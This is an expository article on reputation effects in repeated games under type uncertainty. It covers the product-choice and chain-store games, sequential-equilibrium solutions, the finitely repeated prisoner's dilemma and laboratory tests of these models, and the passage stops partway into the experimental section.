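# Reputation effects in repeated games when a player's type is uncertain

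## Repeated games, player types and what a reputation is

In game theory, a reputation effect is a change in how a player behaves, or in what it earns, that arises because others are unsure what kind of player it is and judge it by its past conduct. For example, a supplier that has delivered good work for years may be one that always does good work, or an ordinary one that would cut corners if that were profitable. As long as buyers cannot tell which it is, the ordinary supplier has a reason to keep behaving well, because buyers who think it is the reliable kind keep coming back. Economists published the first formal models in 1982 and have since applied the idea to central banks that promise low inflation, governments that borrow and firms that sell under a brand name, where others must decide whether a good record makes the next promise believable.

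### The product-choice game

The stage game is the game that players play in a single period. A standard example is the product-choice game, which Mailath (2007) uses to introduce the subject in *Reputation Effects*. A firm chooses high or low effort. At the same time, without seeing the effort, a customer chooses a high-priced or low-priced product. Each cell of the table gives the firm's payoff first and the customer's second.

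| | Customer buys high-priced product | Customer buys low-priced product |
|---|---|---|
| Firm gives high effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Firm gives low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

High effort lowers the firm's payoff by one unit whatever the customer buys. The firm earns 3 rather than 2 by shirking on a high-priced sale, and 1 rather than 0 by shirking on a low-priced one. The customer prefers the high-priced product if the firm exerts high effort (a payoff of 3 rather than 2) and the low-priced product if it shirks (1 rather than 0). She is indifferent between the two when she thinks high and low effort are equally likely.

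A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. In this game's only equilibrium, the firm gives low effort, because that is better for it whichever product the customer buys. The customer foresees this and buys the low-priced product, and each earns 1. Both would do better with high effort and a high-priced sale, but the customer has no reason to believe a promise of high effort, since the firm would break it as soon as the customer had paid.

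Now suppose that the firm could publicly commit to high effort before the customer chose. She would buy the high-priced product and the firm would earn 2. High effort is the firm's Stackelberg action, the action it would choose to commit to publicly, and 2 is its Stackelberg payoff. (The name comes from Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied leaders and followers in markets in 1934.) The firm earns one unit less because it cannot commit, and the theory of reputation is largely about when a track record can substitute for commitment.

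### What repetition adds when everyone knows the firm's type

Suppose the firm meets a new customer every period, forever, and each customer sees everything that happened before. The firm is then a long-lived player, which plays in every period and cares about the future. Each customer is a short-lived player, who buys once and cares only about that purchase.

The firm's discount factor, δ, is the weight it puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period is worth 9 today. A patient player has a δ close to 1. Patience in this sense depends partly on how often the parties deal with each other. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, a firm that makes one sale a year has a δ of about 0.95, while a firm that sells every day has a δ of about 0.9999. Economists multiply the discounted sum of payoffs by 1 − δ to make it comparable with stage-game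 payoffs, so a firm that earns 2 in every period has a repeated-game payoff of 2.

Repetition makes good service possible. Suppose that customers buy the high-priced product as long as the firm has always exerted high effort, and that after a single lapse all later customers buy the low-priced one. A firm that always exerts high effort earns 2 per period. A firm that shirks today earns 3 today and 1 in every later period, a discounted average of 3(1 − δ) + δ = 3 − 2δ. High effort is therefore at least as good as shirking when δ is at least 1/2. The customers' threat to switch is credible because, once everyone expects low effort, the low-priced product is their best choice, and a firm that expects only low-priced sales has no reason to exert high effort.

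Bad service is also possible in equilibrium. If every customer expects low effort whatever the firm's record, she buys the low-priced product, the firm's best reply is low effort, and it earns 1 in every period. Payoffs in between are possible too. Suppose everybody watches a public coin toss before the first period, with heads leading to the good-service equilibrium and tails to the bad-service one. The firm's expected payoff is then 1.5, and a coin with different odds gives a different figure. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, use public lotteries of this kind in their general analysis of such games. For the product-choice game, Mailath states that when δ is at least 1/2, the firm's payoffs in pure-strategy equilibria, where players do not privately randomise, fill the interval from 1 to 2.

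The firm's overall payoff cannot be less than 1, because low effort earns at least that much against any customer. It also cannot exceed 2, even though the firm can earn 3 in a single period by shirking on a high-priced sale. A customer pays the high price only if she thinks high effort is at least as likely as low effort. So in any period with a high-priced sale, the firm must be willing to choose high effort, which never earns more than 2. Fudenberg and colleagues prove the general version for a long-lived player whose opponents see its actions but not the probabilities with which it chose them. When such a player randomizes and happens to draw the more profitable action, its overall payoff does not rise, because later periods must then go worse for it. Otherwise, it would not be willing to take the less profitable action.

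When every player is long-lived, the range of possible outcomes is even wider. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that two sufficiently patient players can reach, in some equilibrium, any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player more than the minimum the other can hold them to. The same is true for three or more players under a technical condition. Repetition can even leave players worse off. Sadler's *Repeated Games, Cooperation, and Network Applications* describes a game in which each player has an action that is best whatever the other does, and both get a payoff of 2 when they choose it. Yet when δ is above 1/2, the repeated game has an equilibrium in which both get only 1 in every period, because any attempt to do better would be followed by a round of mutual harm.

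So someone who knows only a firm's payoffs and patience cannot predict whether it will serve its customers well. The theory is consistent with good service, bad service and most things in between.

### Two meanings of "reputation"

When people say that the firm in the good equilibrium has a reputation for high effort and would lose it by shirking, "reputation" is only a label for behavior that the threat of punishment sustains, and it adds nothing to the analysis. After a hundred periods of high effort, the remaining game is identical to the original one. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, point out that customers therefore have no more reason to expect high effort than they had at the start. They expect it because they are in the good equilibrium. In the bad equilibrium, a hundred periods of high effort would not have changed their expectations.

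"Reputation" can also mean a belief about something hidden. Customers may not know the firm's type, which is its private knowledge of its own payoffs or of the rule it follows. Most likely it is a normal type, which has the payoffs in the table and does whatever earns it most. But perhaps it is a commitment type, which gives high effort in every period because its technology or its owner's character allows nothing else. Past conduct is evidence about which type the customer faces, and so about what the firm will do next. *The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (Cabral, 2005) proposes keeping the word "trust" for cases where the prospect of punishment leads people to expect somebody "to do something", and "reputation" for cases with hidden types, where people believe somebody "to be something".

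The distinction matters when judging a real record. Under the punishment account, a lapse reveals nothing about the firm. Customers leave because each expects the others to leave, and good service could resume if they all agreed to overlook the lapse. Under the belief account, customers learn from the lapse that the firm is not the type that never shirks, and they can't undo that knowledge by agreeing to overlook it.

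Real cases often mix the two. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008), in *Seller Reputation*, give the example of a consultant whose results depend on both skill and effort, neither of which clients can see. Clients then form a view of both what type the consultant is and how a consultant of that type will behave. From here on, though, "reputation" means the probability that observers assign to a player being a particular type after seeing the player's record.

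The commitment type need not be irrational, though it may look odd in a model of self-interested players. As Mailath and Samuelson note, one can describe it just as well by unusual payoffs. For example, a firm that earns 1 whenever it gives high effort and 0 otherwise, regardless of what customers buy, will always give high effort. Customers need only believe there is some probability above zero that the firm is this type, and much of the theory's interest lies in how small that probability can be.

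### How a record changes a belief

Write μ for the probability that customers give to the commitment type before play starts. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then fixes how the belief moves after each period in which they see high effort:

new belief = old belief ÷ probability of high effort that period

The numerator is the old belief alone because the commitment type always gives high effort. The denominator is the total probability of high effort, which is the old belief plus the remaining probability multiplied by the chance that a normal type gives high effort.

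If μ = 1/100 and a normal type gives high effort half the time, the probability of high effort in the first period is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505. Observing it raises the belief that the player is the commitment type to 0.01 ÷ 0.505, or about 2 per cent. The odds of the commitment type start at 1 to 99, and each high effort doubles them, because the commitment type is twice as likely as the normal type to produce it. After five in a row the odds are 32 to 99, a probability of about 24 per cent.

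The effect of a spotless record on observers' belief depends heavily on what they think a normal type would have done in the same position. The table holds μ at 1 per cent and varies only this expectation.

| Chance that a normal type gives high effort | Belief after 1 high effort | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| 50% | 2% | 24% | 91% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
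| 100% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Ten periods of good conduct almost prove the player's type in the top row but are no evidence of it in the bottom row. Good conduct is informative to the extent that an ordinary player would have been tempted to behave otherwise. Creditors learn very little when a bank repays a loan on a day when it would have gained nothing by defaulting. The types in the bottom row are pooling, which means that they act alike, so observers learn nothing. Observers do learn when types are separating, which means that they act differently.

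The theory is hard, and interesting, because the normal type chooses which row it is in. It knows that customers draw these inferences and chooses its effort accordingly. The more attractive it is to pass for the commitment type, the more normal firms will imitate that type, and the less customers can infer about a firm's type from a good record.

A customer may not mind whether a firm is the commitment type or a normal firm imitating it, because she cares about the product she is about to buy, and both serve her equally well. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, stresses that steady good conduct only has to persuade observers that it will continue, not that the player is committed. Persuading them of this is enough to guarantee a sufficiently patient firm close to its Stackelberg payoff, however small μ is.

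Bad news changes the belief much faster than good news in this example. A single low effort sends the belief to zero, since the commitment type never shirks, and no later effort can raise it again. The belief falls less sharply when customers see only results, which depend partly on luck. Cabral works out the belief for a seller whose products sometimes fail even if the seller is good. Suppose a good seller's products work nine times in ten and a bad seller's five times in ten, and buyers start out thinking the two equally likely. Five successes in a row raise the belief that the seller is good to 95 per cent, and a failure after that lowers it only to 79 per cent.

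### What to ask of an argument from reputation

Before relying on a track record, one has to ask which types observers think possible, because much of this depends on the types the example assumed. Mailath notes that if customers suspect only that the firm might be one that always shirks, the equilibria are much the same as if they had no doubt at all. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis urge anyone who applies these models to ask also what the reputation is for. A builder's record of always finishing on time, for example, does not show that the wiring is safe.

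Reputation effects also depend on who the observers are and what they see. Under perfect monitoring they see the action itself, while under imperfect monitoring they see only a noisy signal of it, such as a good or a bad meal. A customer who never hears how the firm treated the previous one cannot hold it against the firm. An observer who expects to keep playing may have reasons to act that a one-time buyer does not. The length of the game matters because a firm that is about to close has no future customers to impress. Good conduct also has to be recognisable. A doctor who rightly prescribes nothing may look to the patient exactly like one who did not bother to make a diagnosis.

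## Solving a game of known length when there is a small doubt about a player's type

When everyone knows which period will be the last, a player has no future customers to impress in that period. This undermines reputation in every earlier period too, so a good record never matters. In 1982, three connected papers showed that a small doubt about a player's type can prevent this.

### The chain-store paradox

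Selten (1974) set out the difficulty in *The Chain Store Paradox* with a story about a chain of shops. As Trockel recounts it in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (1986), the chain has a branch in each of 20 towns, and each town has one potential competitor. The competitors decide in turn whether to open a shop. If one does, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war. Everyone sees every decision, and the payoffs are the same in every town.

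| | Chain earns | Competitor earns |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 5 | 1 |
| Competitor enters, chain shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, chain starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

In the twentieth town the chain has no later competitor to frighten, so it will share the market and earn 2 rather than 0. The twentieth competitor knows this and enters. In the nineteenth town, a price war would be worthwhile only if it kept the twentieth competitor out, and that competitor will enter whatever happens. So the chain shares the nineteenth market as well, and the nineteenth competitor enters. The same argument applies to the eighteenth town and so on back to the first. All 20 competitors enter, the chain never fights, and it earns 40. Game theorists call this method of solving a game from its last move to its first backward induction.

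The chain might do better by trying to deter its competitors. Trockel supposes that it fights the first seven, earning nothing in those towns, and that the next nine then stay away. Those nine towns alone bring in 45.

Selten saw no mistake in the induction, but he expected well-informed people to disregard it. He called this "disturbing disagreement between plausible game behavior and game theoretical reasoning" a paradox, and explained it by the limits of human rationality. The induction is so hard to accept because it rules out learning. As Milgrom and Roberts observe in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982), even if the chain had fought every previous competitor, the next one would still expect it not to fight.

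Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed that each player should assign probabilities to what the others will do later, as in a single-person decision problem. A competitor that has just watched seven price wars could then reasonably expect an eighth. But the analyst has to assume those probabilities. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, agreed with Rosenthal that the problem came from how much Selten's players know about each other, and showed how to derive the competitors' expectations within the game.

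### Solving the game from the end

Kreps and Wilson rescale the payoffs. An entrant earns 0 if it stays out, b if it enters and the monopolist gives way, and b − 1 if it enters and the monopolist fights, where b is between 0 and 1. The monopolist earns a in a market that nobody enters, 0 if it gives way to an entrant and −1 if it fights, where a is greater than 1. Selten's payoffs correspond to b = 1/2 and a = 3/2. The entrants are numbered by how many markets are left, so entrant 1 is the last to decide and entrant 3 is the third from last.

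The entrants initially believe that the monopolist is "strong" with probability μ. A strong monopolist gains more from fighting than from giving way, even in a single market, so it always fights and is the commitment type. A "weak" monopolist has the ordinary payoffs and is the normal type.

The solution is a sequential equilibrium, in which every player acts optimally at every point given its beliefs, and beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The optimality requirement excludes empty threats. For example, a weak monopolist cannot deter the last entrant by announcing that it will fight, because it would not want to fight once the entrant had come in.

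An entrant that expects a fight with probability f gets an average payoff of b(1 − f) + (b − 1)f = b − f from entering, so it enters if f is below b. In the last market only a strong monopolist fights, so entrant 1 enters if p, the probability it assigns to the monopolist being strong, is below b.

With two markets left, a weak monopolist that fights loses 1 now and later gains a, which is greater than 1, if entrant 1 stays out. When p is above b, it fights for certain. Since both types fight, the entrants learn nothing, p stays above b, and entrant 1 stays out.

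When p is below b, a weak monopolist must randomise between fighting and not fighting. If entrants expected it always to fight, a fight would leave p below b, entrant 1 would still come in, and the weak monopolist would gain nothing by fighting. If they expected it never to fight, a single fight would convince them that it was strong, so it would want to fight. It therefore fights with the probability that makes a fight raise the belief to exactly b, which leaves entrant 1 indifferent between entering and staying out. Entrant 1 then stays out with probability 1/a, which makes the weak monopolist indifferent too, since by fighting it loses 1 and has a 1/a chance of gaining a.

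By Bayes' rule, the belief after a fight is p ÷ f. For this to equal b, the overall probability of a fight must be p/b. Entrant 2 enters if that is below b, or in other words if p is below b². Repeating the argument one market further back gives b³, then b⁴, and so on. The complete solution is as follows:

- Entrant n stays out if p is above bⁿ and enters if p is below it. If the two are equal, it stays out with probability 1/a.
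- A weak monopolist facing entrant n fights for certain if p is at least bⁿ⁻¹. Otherwise it fights with probability p(1 − bⁿ⁻¹) ÷ ((1 − p)bⁿ⁻¹), which is zero in the last market.
- After a fight, the belief becomes the larger of p and bⁿ⁻¹. It does not change if the entrant stays out, and it drops to zero for good if the monopolist gives way.

### A worked example

Kreps and Wilson illustrate the solution with b = 1/2 and μ = 1/10. The last two rows of the table apply when the monopolist has fought every earlier entrant and the previous entrant came in.

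| Markets left | Belief before the entrant decides | Threshold bⁿ | What the entrant does | Chance that a weak monopolist would fight | Belief after a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1/10 | 1/32 or less | Stays out | 1 | 1/10 |
| 4 | 1/10 | 1/16 | Stays out | 7/9 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/10 | 1/8 | Enters | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | Either | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Either | 0 | – |

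With three markets left, a fight must raise the belief to b² = 1/4, so its overall probability must be 1/10 ÷ 1/4 = 0.4. The strong monopolist accounts for 0.1 of this. The weak monopolist, which has probability 0.9, accounts for the other 0.3, so it must fight one time in three. Entrant 3 expects to earn 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and enters. Entrant 4 would have faced a fight with probability 1/10 ÷ 1/8 = 0.8 and lost 0.3 on average, so it stayed out.

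If entrant 3 enters and is fought, the belief rises to 1/4, and entrant 2 is indifferent between entering and staying out. If entrant 2 enters, the probability of a fight is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, and a second fight raises the belief to 1/4 ÷ 1/2 = 1/2. If entrant 2 stays out, the belief remains at 1/4, which is below the last threshold, so entrant 1 certainly enters.

Entrants 4 and 3 both see a monopolist that nobody has challenged, and they hold the same belief about it, but one stays out and the other enters. Their situations differ only in the number of markets left, and therefore in how much a weak monopolist would gain by bluffing, so the record alone is not enough to judge a threat.

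In Selten's game with 20 towns, the small doubt raises a weak monopolist's expected payoff to 91, from 40 when everyone knows that it is weak. The monopolist has the first 17 towns to itself and earns 5 in each. Its expected total from the last three is 6, the same as if it had shared them at 2 each. Kreps and Wilson note that a far smaller doubt also deters entry. If entrants put the chance of a strong monopolist at one in a thousand, they stay out while more than ten markets remain.

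The number of markets protected also depends on b. If b is 0.9, an entrant gains much if the incumbent doesn't fight and loses little if it does, and the threshold falls slowly as one counts back from the last market. With 20 markets left it is still 0.12, so a doubt of one in ten would not keep out even the first of Selten's competitors.

### How much depends on the details

To deter entry, the weak monopolist must care enough about future payoffs. If its discount factor δ is above 1/a, discounting changes only the entrants' odds of staying out. If δ is below 1/(a + 1), the monopolist gives way to the first entrant. With Selten's payoffs, these limits are 2/3 and 2/5. Between these limits, the monopolist still fights early on, but play near the end is more complicated.

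The solution also assumes that entrants do not take a fight as a sign of weakness. Kreps and Wilson describe another sequential equilibrium, with two markets, b = 1/2 and μ = 2/3, in which the monopolist gives way to the first entrant whether it is strong or weak, because the last entrant would take a fight as a sign of weakness and come in. Bayes' rule allows this inference because a fight has zero probability in this equilibrium. Kreps and Wilson rule it out by requiring "plausible" beliefs, meaning that entrants never think the monopolist is less likely to be strong after it fights than after it gives way. The course of play is then unique unless μ exactly equals one of the thresholds.

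One could object that they made reputation too easy to lose, since giving way once destroys it forever. They agree, and suggest that a reputation may be powerful because it is fragile. In the example above, the weak monopolist fights in the early markets only because it would lose all the later ones if it gave way.

The outcome also depends on whether the entrant has a reputation of its own. Suppose the monopolist repeatedly meets the same entrant, which may be a type that profits from entering even if it has to fight. Each player then tries to convince the other that it will never give in. In every round, a weak player gives in with only a small probability, and both players lose money until one of them gives in. An entrant that plays only once has little reason to bluff like this.

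Trockel asked whether deterrence could arise even if everybody knew the monopolist to be weak, because he was not satisfied with an answer that changes what the players know. In his version, the monopolist privately chooses its response before it learns whether the competitor has entered. A competitor must then form a belief about a decision already made, and there is an equilibrium in which competitors expect aggression and stay out. Trockel argues that changing the order of moves leaves the decision problem essentially the same. But the equilibrium in which everyone enters and the monopolist shares the market also remains, so his version shows only that deterrence is possible.

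### Behavioral rules and common knowledge

Kreps and Wilson's strong monopolist has unusual payoffs. Milgrom and Roberts assume instead that any firm that weighs up its profits would rather share a single market than fight. Their entrants suspect, with a small probability, that the firm is following a simple rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. They suggest that entrants might suspect this because the firm may be playing a larger game that outsiders cannot see, may have bound itself in advance, or may make decisions as a group, whose choices need not maximise anything.

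In Milgrom and Roberts's model, only the firm knows how much a price war would cost it, and only each entrant knows what it could earn elsewhere, so nobody needs to randomise. The firm fights if its cost is below a cutoff, which falls as the end of the game approaches, so fewer and fewer types are willing to fight. Milgrom and Roberts prove that this is the only sequential equilibrium. They need no extra condition on beliefs, because a firm that follows the rule of always fighting cannot give way, so a single peaceful response shows that the firm is not following that rule.

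They also calculate the maximum number of entrants a firm would face if it always fought. Suppose an entrant earns 1 if it enters peacefully, 0 if there is a price war, and at least 0.75 if it stays out. If entrants initially see about a one in a thousand chance that the firm is bound by the always-fight rule, at most four will enter, however many markets there are. The limit is nine at one in a million and 14 at one in a billion. Each fight makes the rule seem more likely to later entrants, so a few fights are enough to deter entry even when the initial probability is tiny.

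A firm with an effective threat will therefore rarely have to carry it out, so its record of fighting is hard to interpret. A firm that has hardly ever fought may have a fearsome reputation, or it may never have faced a serious challenge. Milgrom and Roberts warn antitrust authorities against dismissing predatory pricing as irrational merely because each price war loses money.

A game without a last period can also sustain deterrence, even with no doubt about types. But Milgrom and Roberts show that if the firm is patient enough, such a game has uncountably many equilibria, including one in which every competitor enters and the firm always shares. The repeated product-choice game with a known type has the same weakness, because good and bad service are both possible. In the chain-store game, a known end combined with a small doubt gives a definite prediction.

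Milgrom and Roberts trace Selten's result to an assumption of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Selten's induction works only if it is common knowledge that the monopolist prefers sharing to fighting. They show with a small example that the induction can fail even if every player knows this.

A firm faces two entrants in turn. A fight costs it 0.2, an uncontested market earns it 1, and sharing earns it 0. Each entrant gets 1 from a peaceful entry, 0 from a fight and 0.8 from staying out. There are three equally likely situations:

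| Situation | What the firm is like | What the second entrant knows |
|---|---|---|
| A | Always fights | Cannot tell A from B |
| B | Prefers to share | Cannot tell A from B |
| C | Prefers to share | Knows that the situation is C |

The first entrant always knows which situation holds. The firm knows its own preferences but cannot tell B from C, so it does not know whether the second entrant has learned those preferences.

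Suppose that the situation is C. All three players know that the firm would rather share. But if the first entrant came in, the firm would fight, because it thinks there is an even chance that the situation is B. In B, the second entrant would still be unable to rule out A after seeing the fight, so it would expect only 0.5 from entering and would stay out. By fighting, the firm loses 0.2 but has an even chance of gaining 1, so it gains 0.3 on average. The first entrant works this out and stays out, even though it knows that the firm would rather share.

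This means that private information about the person making a threat may be of little help in judging it. An entrant may be sure that a monopolist is bluffing and still do best to stay out if the monopolist hopes to impress someone else. Kreps and Wilson call common knowledge of payoffs a very strong assumption for any real case.

### Cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma

Backward induction also rules out reputation effects in games where a reputation would benefit both sides. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T, which is above 1, and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S, which is below 0. T + S is less than 2, so taking turns exploiting each other is worse for the players than mutual cooperation. In any single round,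 defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does. If the number of rounds is common knowledge, both players therefore defect in the last round, so they also defect in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

People in experiments still often cooperate for some time. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) asked whether a small doubt about a player's type could make this rational. They call the players Row and Column. Column assigns probability μ to Row being a type that can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. Otherwise Row is rational, which is the normal type in this game.

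Kreps and colleagues prove a result that holds in every sequential equilibrium by comparing what Row can gain from defecting with what he could lose. They do not calculate the equilibrium itself, because play near the end is too complicated.

If Row ever departs from tit-for-tat, it becomes common knowledge that he is rational. Backward induction then applies, so both players defect in every remaining round and earn nothing more. Row therefore always answers a defection with a defection, as tit-for-tat would, because cooperating would lower his payoff in that round and reveal that he is rational. The remaining question is whether he defects after Column has cooperated.

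Suppose n rounds remain and Column cooperated in the previous one. She can keep cooperating until Row first defects, then defect in every later round. This earns her n against a tit-for-tat player and at worst S against a rational one, so she can expect at least μn + S. If she defected in the previous round, a tit-for-tat player will defect in the next one, and she must cooperate in that round to restore cooperation. She can then expect at least μ(n − 1) + 2S.

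Row can also guarantee himself a minimum payoff by playing tit-for-tat to the end. Column then gets at least her own guaranteed payoff, and a tit-for-tat player never finishes more than T − S behind its opponent. Row can therefore get at least μ(n − 1) + 3S − T, whatever Column's last move was.

Now let Column cooperate and Row consider defecting with n rounds left. Defecting earns him at most T, and then nothing. If he cooperates, he gets at least S in this round and can count on at least μ(n − 2) + 3S − T from the rest. Cooperating is better if

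μ(n − 2) + 4S − T > T, which means n > (2T − 4S + 2μ) ÷ μ.

While more rounds than this remain, a rational Row always imitates tit-for-tat. Column therefore learns nothing about his type from his play, so her belief stays at μ and the calculation still holds. In some equilibria she occasionally defects, but Row retaliates each time and she ends up worse off. The total number of rounds in which either player defects therefore has an upper bound that does not depend on the length of the game.

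With T = 1.5, S = −1 and μ = 0.1, the bound is (3 + 4 + 0.2) ÷ 0.1 = 72 rounds. In a game of 1,000 rounds, Row plays tit-for-tat for at least the first 928. A game of 60 rounds is shorter than the bound, so the result does not guarantee that Row plays tit-for-tat in any round.

The bound rises much faster as the doubt shrinks than the number of exposed markets in the chain-store game does:

| Probability μ of the special type | Prisoner's dilemma: final rounds in which Row might depart from tit-for-tat | Chain store with b = 1/2: final markets that an entrant might enter |
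|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 702 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 7,002 | 9 |

Part of the gap comes from the method of proof. The chain-store figures are exact and account for how quickly a few fights change the entrants' minds. The prisoner's dilemma figures are only upper limits, from a proof that ignores what Column might learn near the end. Kreps and colleagues point out that these limits are loose. Even if Column were certain she faced tit-for-tat, a closely related bound would allow for defection in the last ten rounds, although she should defect only in the very last. Andreoni and Miller tested the model on people in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, and it appeared to predict their behavior well.

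Here too, cooperation can survive even when neither player is deceived. Suppose that Row is rational, Column knows this, and Row knows that she knows, but Column is not sure that Row knows. Row still plays tit-for-tat until near the end, and Column acts as if she were deceived because she also profits from the pretence. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the game's length is also enough to allow cooperation, without any special types.

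### When the doubt concerns only the payoffs of a single round

No set of single-round payoffs, added up over the game, would make a player always want to play tit-for-tat. Kreps and colleagues therefore tried a second model, in which the only doubt is about the payoffs of the stage game. A player may be a type that enjoys mutual cooperation, which they represent by a T below 1. Such a player prefers cooperating with a cooperator to exploiting one, but still prefers to defect against a defector.

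Doubt about Row's payoffs alone does not change the result. Everyone knows that Column will defect in the last round, so Row will defect too, even if he enjoys cooperation, because he enjoys it only when it is mutual. Nothing in the second-to-last round can alter this, so Column defects in that round as well, and the same backward induction applies to every earlier round.

If each player sees a small chance that the other enjoys cooperating, there is an equilibrium in which both cooperate until the last few rounds. In this equilibrium, a single defection would convince the other player that the defector has ordinary payoffs, and both would defect from then on. But cooperation is not the only possible outcome, because even two players who were certain that they both enjoyed cooperating would defect if each expected the other to. By contrast, a small chance that a player is committed to tit-for-tat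 guarantees cooperation in a long enough game.

In *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, Weinstein and Yildiz (2016) later showed that the limitation is specific to this model. They proved that any finitely repeated game with commitment types is strategically equivalent to one in which players are uncertain only about stage payoffs. The right uncertainty about payoffs can therefore reproduce the classic reputation results, including those that rely on a type as peculiar as tit-for-tat. The analyst still has to choose that uncertainty, and Kreps and Wilson had already suspected that a clever choice could produce almost any result.

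## Testing the prediction on people in the laboratory

Reputation models of games with a known length predict that a normal type will imitate the commitment type at first and stop near the end, at a point that depends on μ and the payoffs. People who meet a new partner every time, and whose past nobody can see, should not behave this way.

Other explanations of cooperation make different predictions. If some people like to cooperate, they should also do so with strangers. If people cooperate because they have not yet understood the game, their behavior should change as they play it again with new partners. If they can think only a few moves ahead, they should cooperate more in longer games because the end is further off. Experimenters control the payoffs and the length of the game, but they have much less control over what their subjects believe about one another, and this has caused most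 of the trouble in interpreting the results.

### Lending to a borrower who may be honest

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, used a lending game in which a borrower meets eight lenders in turn. Each lender knows what happened with the earlier lenders and either makes a loan or refuses. A borrower who gets a loan repays it or defaults. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, gives the payoffs for the sessions in which one borrower in three was honest.

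| | Lender earns | Normal borrower earns |
|---|---|---|
| No loan | 10 | 10 |
| Loan repaid | 40 | 60 |
| Default | −100 | 150 |

The experimenters made some borrowers honest by paying them the most when they repaid, and told all participants what share of borrowers were of this type. That share, μ, was nominally 1/3 in these sessions.

A lender does better by lending if the chance of repayment is above 11/14, or about 79 per cent. Kreps and Wilson's solution of the chain-store game applies with this figure in place of b. A normal borrower should repay with certainty in the first three periods. If lenders keep lending, the borrower should repay with a probability of 81 per cent in the fourth period, 65 per cent in the fifth, 58 per cent in the sixth, 44 per cent in the seventh and zero in the last.

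After many repetitions of the eight-period game, play roughly matched the prediction. Defaults became more common towards the end, but borrowers repaid more often and for longer than predicted. Some lenders also made loans to borrowers who had already defaulted, which makes no sense in the model. Camerer and Weigelt suggested that lenders came to the experiment already believing that some supposedly normal borrowers would behave honestly anyway. If lenders put that share at 17 per cent, normal borrowers could safely imitate honest ones for longer. In the example above, this "homemade prior" moves the first predicted defaults from the fourth period to the fifth.

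The same figure of about 17 per cent fitted both the sessions with 10 per cent honest borrowers and those with 33 per cent. Camerer and Weigelt then ran sessions with no honest borrowers and again estimated about 17 per cent. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they calculated each estimate from a single period, the one in which defaults first became common.

Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, put the theory to a harder test. They got similar results with Camerer and Weigelt's payoffs, then reduced what a normal borrower earned by defaulting. The theory predicts no change in borrowers' behavior, even though default is less tempting. Once a normal borrower starts to randomise, it does so at the rate that keeps lenders indifferent, which depends only on the lenders' payoffs.

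Lenders should lend less often, randomising at the rate that keeps the borrower indifferent between defaulting now and repaying in the hope of another loan. With the payoffs in the table, repaying earns the borrower 90 less than defaulting now, and another loan is worth 140 more than a refusal, so lenders should lend 90/140, or 64 per cent, of the time. If default paid only 100, the figure would be 40/90, or 44 per cent.

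Both predictions failed. Subjects responded systematically to the new payoffs, but not in the direction the theory predicts, and Ochs and Neral showed that a homemade prior could not reconcile the theory with this behavior. Ochs and Neral's design differed from the original in ways that might matter. The game had six periods, and the borrower faced the same lender throughout, so the lender may also have wanted a reputation, such as one for lending until the first default. But these features were the same before and after the change in payoffs, so they can hardly explain the failure by themselves.

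Schmidt later estimated the homemade prior from all periods of both experiments, leaving out the first third of each session, when subjects were still learning, and allowing for occasional mistakes.

| Design | Games used | Estimated homemade prior | Range across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camerer and Weigelt, no honest borrowers | 127 | 20% | 19–55% |
| Camerer and Weigelt, 10% honest | 144 | 19% | 9–31% |
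| Camerer and Weigelt, 33% honest | 173 | 7% | 7–21% |
| Ochs and Neral, original payoffs | 180 | 6% | 5–11% |
| Ochs and Neral, default less profitable | 240 | 30% | 27–33% |

A belief people bring from ordinary life should not jump from 6 to 30 per cent because the experimenter has changed one payoff, so the estimate seems to reflect errors in the model. Still, the reputation models with a homemade prior fitted much better than an alternative Schmidt tried, in which people lend and repay at fixed rates regardless of what has happened before.

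### Fighting entrants and teaching them

Experiments on the chain-store game also gave the theory mixed support. In Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, one monopolist faced different entrants over eight periods. Weak monopolists often fought all the early entrants, even when the experimenters had not created any strong monopolists for them to imitate. So people will accept losses to scare off later competitors, as Milgrom and Roberts had argued firms might. But play contradicted several of Kreps and Wilson's more detailed predictions and also departed from more general versions of the model.

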